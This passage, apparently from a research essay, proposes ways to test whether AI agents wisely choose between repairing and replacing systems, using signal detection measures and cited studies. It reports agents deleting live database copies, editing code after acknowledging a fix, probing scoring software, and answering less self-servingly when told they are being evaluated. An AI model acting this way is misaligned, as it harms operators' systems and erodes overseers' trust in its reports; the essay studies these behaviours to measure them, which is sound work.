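A planner that chooses repair in both versions isn't showing a bias if switching costs much more than repairing. The researchers would have to give repairing and switching the same cost in both versions.

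An agent can answer consistently and still judge badly, because one that always defers to the newcomer would pass a consistency test while discarding good systems. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, each model played the old system in one version of a scenario and its proposed successor in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored whichever system it was assigned in only 3.5 percent of scenarios, the lowest rate of any model. But when the test used real benchmark results, the model agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores.

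### Reporting both errors

If a test counts only the systems that an agent replaced when it should have repaired them, an agent that never replaces anything will get a perfect score, even if it repairs systems that it should have replaced.

Reducing one error can increase the other, as Gloaguen and colleagues found when they told agents to reproduce each bug first and change nothing if it was gone. On projects where the bug was already fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 80.5 percent of tasks, up from 65 percent. But on projects with a faulty or incomplete fix, which did need edits, it edited the code in only 18.7 percent of tasks, down from 29.3 percent. The instruction seems to have made the agent more reluctant to act without making it much better at recognizing when to act.

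Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgments, separates these two things. Let H be the share of cases in which the agent replaces a system and replacement is right, out of all the cases where it is right. Let F be the share in which the agent replaces a system that it should have repaired, out of all the cases where repair is right. Then:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

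lean = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 0.50, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Sensitivity measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of case apart, and a score of 0 means it can't. The lean, which Dong and colleagues call the criterion, measures how readily the agent chooses replacement in general.

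Here are the results of an invented test with equal numbers of both kinds of case:

| | Agent | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace when replacement is right (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Replace when repair is right (F) | 40% | 15% |
| Correct choices overall | 70% | 72.5% |
| Sensitivity | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Lean | −0.29 | +0.39 |

The agent and the developers have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. The agent wrongly replaces 40 percent of the systems it should repair and misses 20 percent of the justified replacements, so its lean is negative. The developers wrongly replace 15 percent and miss 40 percent, so their lean is positive. A planner that made both errors at the same rate would have a lean of 0.

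In Dong and colleagues' test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

The best lean depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often replacement is right, so it isn't always 0. According to the theory, the agent's lean of −0.29 would be ideal if a wrongful replacement did about 0.7 times as much harm as a missed one, and the developers' lean would be ideal if it did about 1.7 times as much. Deleting a live database by mistake usually does far more harm than keeping an old one for another month, so in that setting even the developers would be too quick to replace. If replacement were right in only one case in ten, the agent would choose correctly 62 percent of the time and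 the developers 82.5 percent.

A test with 100 independent cases of each kind would be enough to detect the difference in lean between the agent and the developers. Their gap of 0.69 would be about five times its standard error, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The gap in sensitivity would be smaller than its standard error and might well be due to chance. Repeated runs on the same case don't count as independent cases, because they share its difficulty.

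These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this was false for three language models judging facts. Researchers should therefore also publish H and F, and check whether their conclusions still hold under a version of the theory that allows unequal variation.

### What the agent does before it deletes anything

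Two agents can make the same choice with very different amounts of care. Researchers can check the log of an agent's tool calls to see whether, before deleting anything, the agent read the system's history and searched for programs or people that depend on the system. This helps test whether the agent followed the principle of Chesterton's fence, which is to find out why something exists before removing it.

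Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on bugs that developers had already fixed. The model had looked at the project's change history in 63.8 percent of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, compared with 31.4 percent of the runs where it made unneeded edits. It had tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49.2 percent of the correct runs and 30 percent of the others.

But an agent that inspects the code first may still change it. When the researchers told the agent to reproduce the bug but didn't mention the option of changing nothing, it tried this before editing in 70 percent of runs, up from 42.5 percent. It still left the code alone in only 65.5 percent of runs, about the same as before. Whether an agent inspects the code is therefore worth reporting alongside what it chooses to do, but not as a substitute.

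A careful agent would also try to make a replacement reversible, for example by copying the old database first or keeping the old program running for a month. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how someone could recover from them. Researchers could record each plan's class and whether the agent passed over a more reversible plan.

Restoring the old files doesn't always undo the harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) distinguishes damage that an agent's tools can't reverse, such as deleted records or sent messages, from changes made without the required approval. An agent can reset an unapproved change, but it will still have acted without approval.

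Destructive actions may also be too rare to show up in a single run. *InfraBench* (2026) reviewed logs from 515 trials of agents that maintain servers and flagged three destructive file operations, including deleting a database's live copies and wiping a machine to make it rejoin a network. If an agent does something like this in 2 percent of runs, 50 runs have a 64 percent chance of showing it at least once. *InfraBench* also checks afterwards whether the data survived, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the logs.

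Finally, researchers should compare the agent's stated plan with what it did. An agent might plan a small repair and then replace a module, or plan a migration and then copy the old code. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce a bug that was already fixed, it acknowledged the fix in 79.5 percent of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. It therefore edited the code despite acknowledging the fix in at least 14 percent of runs. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model labeled the logs and sometimes disagreed with people.

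### Problems the test would face

Disputed answers are the hardest problem, especially in policy. Experts who agree on what a housing reform would do may still disagree about whether tenants or taxpayers should come first. Dropping every disputed case would leave mostly easy ones, and an agent's preference for replacement probably matters most when the decision is close. Researchers could score the cases where experts agree and report the agent's choices in disputed cases separately, without calling them right or wrong.

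The wording of the prompt can change the result as much as the choice of model does. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied attempts to push models toward one answer. The models' lean toward an answer shifted in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move in both directions, while their sensitivity shifted in only three. The study concludes that the lean is a property of the model and prompt together, so a fair test needs several neutral wordings.

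Even meaningless details, such as an option's label or position, affect models' choices. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested 59 model versions on choices where every option was acceptable, and the labels skewed the answers in 743 of 1,053 tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three older models chose the first option in an opinion survey 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent by chance. A test should therefore list replacement first in half the questions and vary its label. Dong and colleagues also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", and found that some models that had seemed reluctant to act mainly preferred the word "no".

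An agent's preference could also depend on who built the existing system. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when told the answer was its own, but not when told it came from another model. An agent might likewise keep code it wrote itself but replace the same code if someone else wrote it. The prompt should state that someone else built the system, or the test should deliberately vary the stated builder.

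The harness can change the result even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Wynter's tool normally warns the agent when a new file has disappeared. With the warning turned off, runs in which the feature disappeared rose from 2 to 29 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0 to 17 for Fable 5.1, out of 125 each. Researchers should therefore repeat the test in other harnesses before attributing a result to the model.

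For a human baseline, developers would have to see the same files as the agent, have enough time to read them, and choose before learning what the agent did. The fixes in a project's history are a weaker comparison, because the developers who wrote them had other information and perhaps a deadline. If an agent can rewrite a program in a day and a team would need a year, they may both be right to choose differently, so the fairest comparison would ask developers what the agent should do rather than what they would do themselves.

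Some models may also recognize the test. When Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation" to their prompt, the rate of self-serving answers fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B but barely changed for the ordinary version. In 22 of the 27 actions that reviewers flagged in *InfraBench*, the agent tried to probe the scoring software. Researchers could use real maintenance requests in working copies of real systems, keep the scoring software out of reach, and compare the results with logs of the same agent's everyday work.

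A result from one field may not apply in another. Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation between how models leaned on questions about physical tools and how they leaned on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool. An agent could readily replace a server but hesitate to replace a pension system, so researchers should report results for code, organizations and policy separately before averaging them into a single score.
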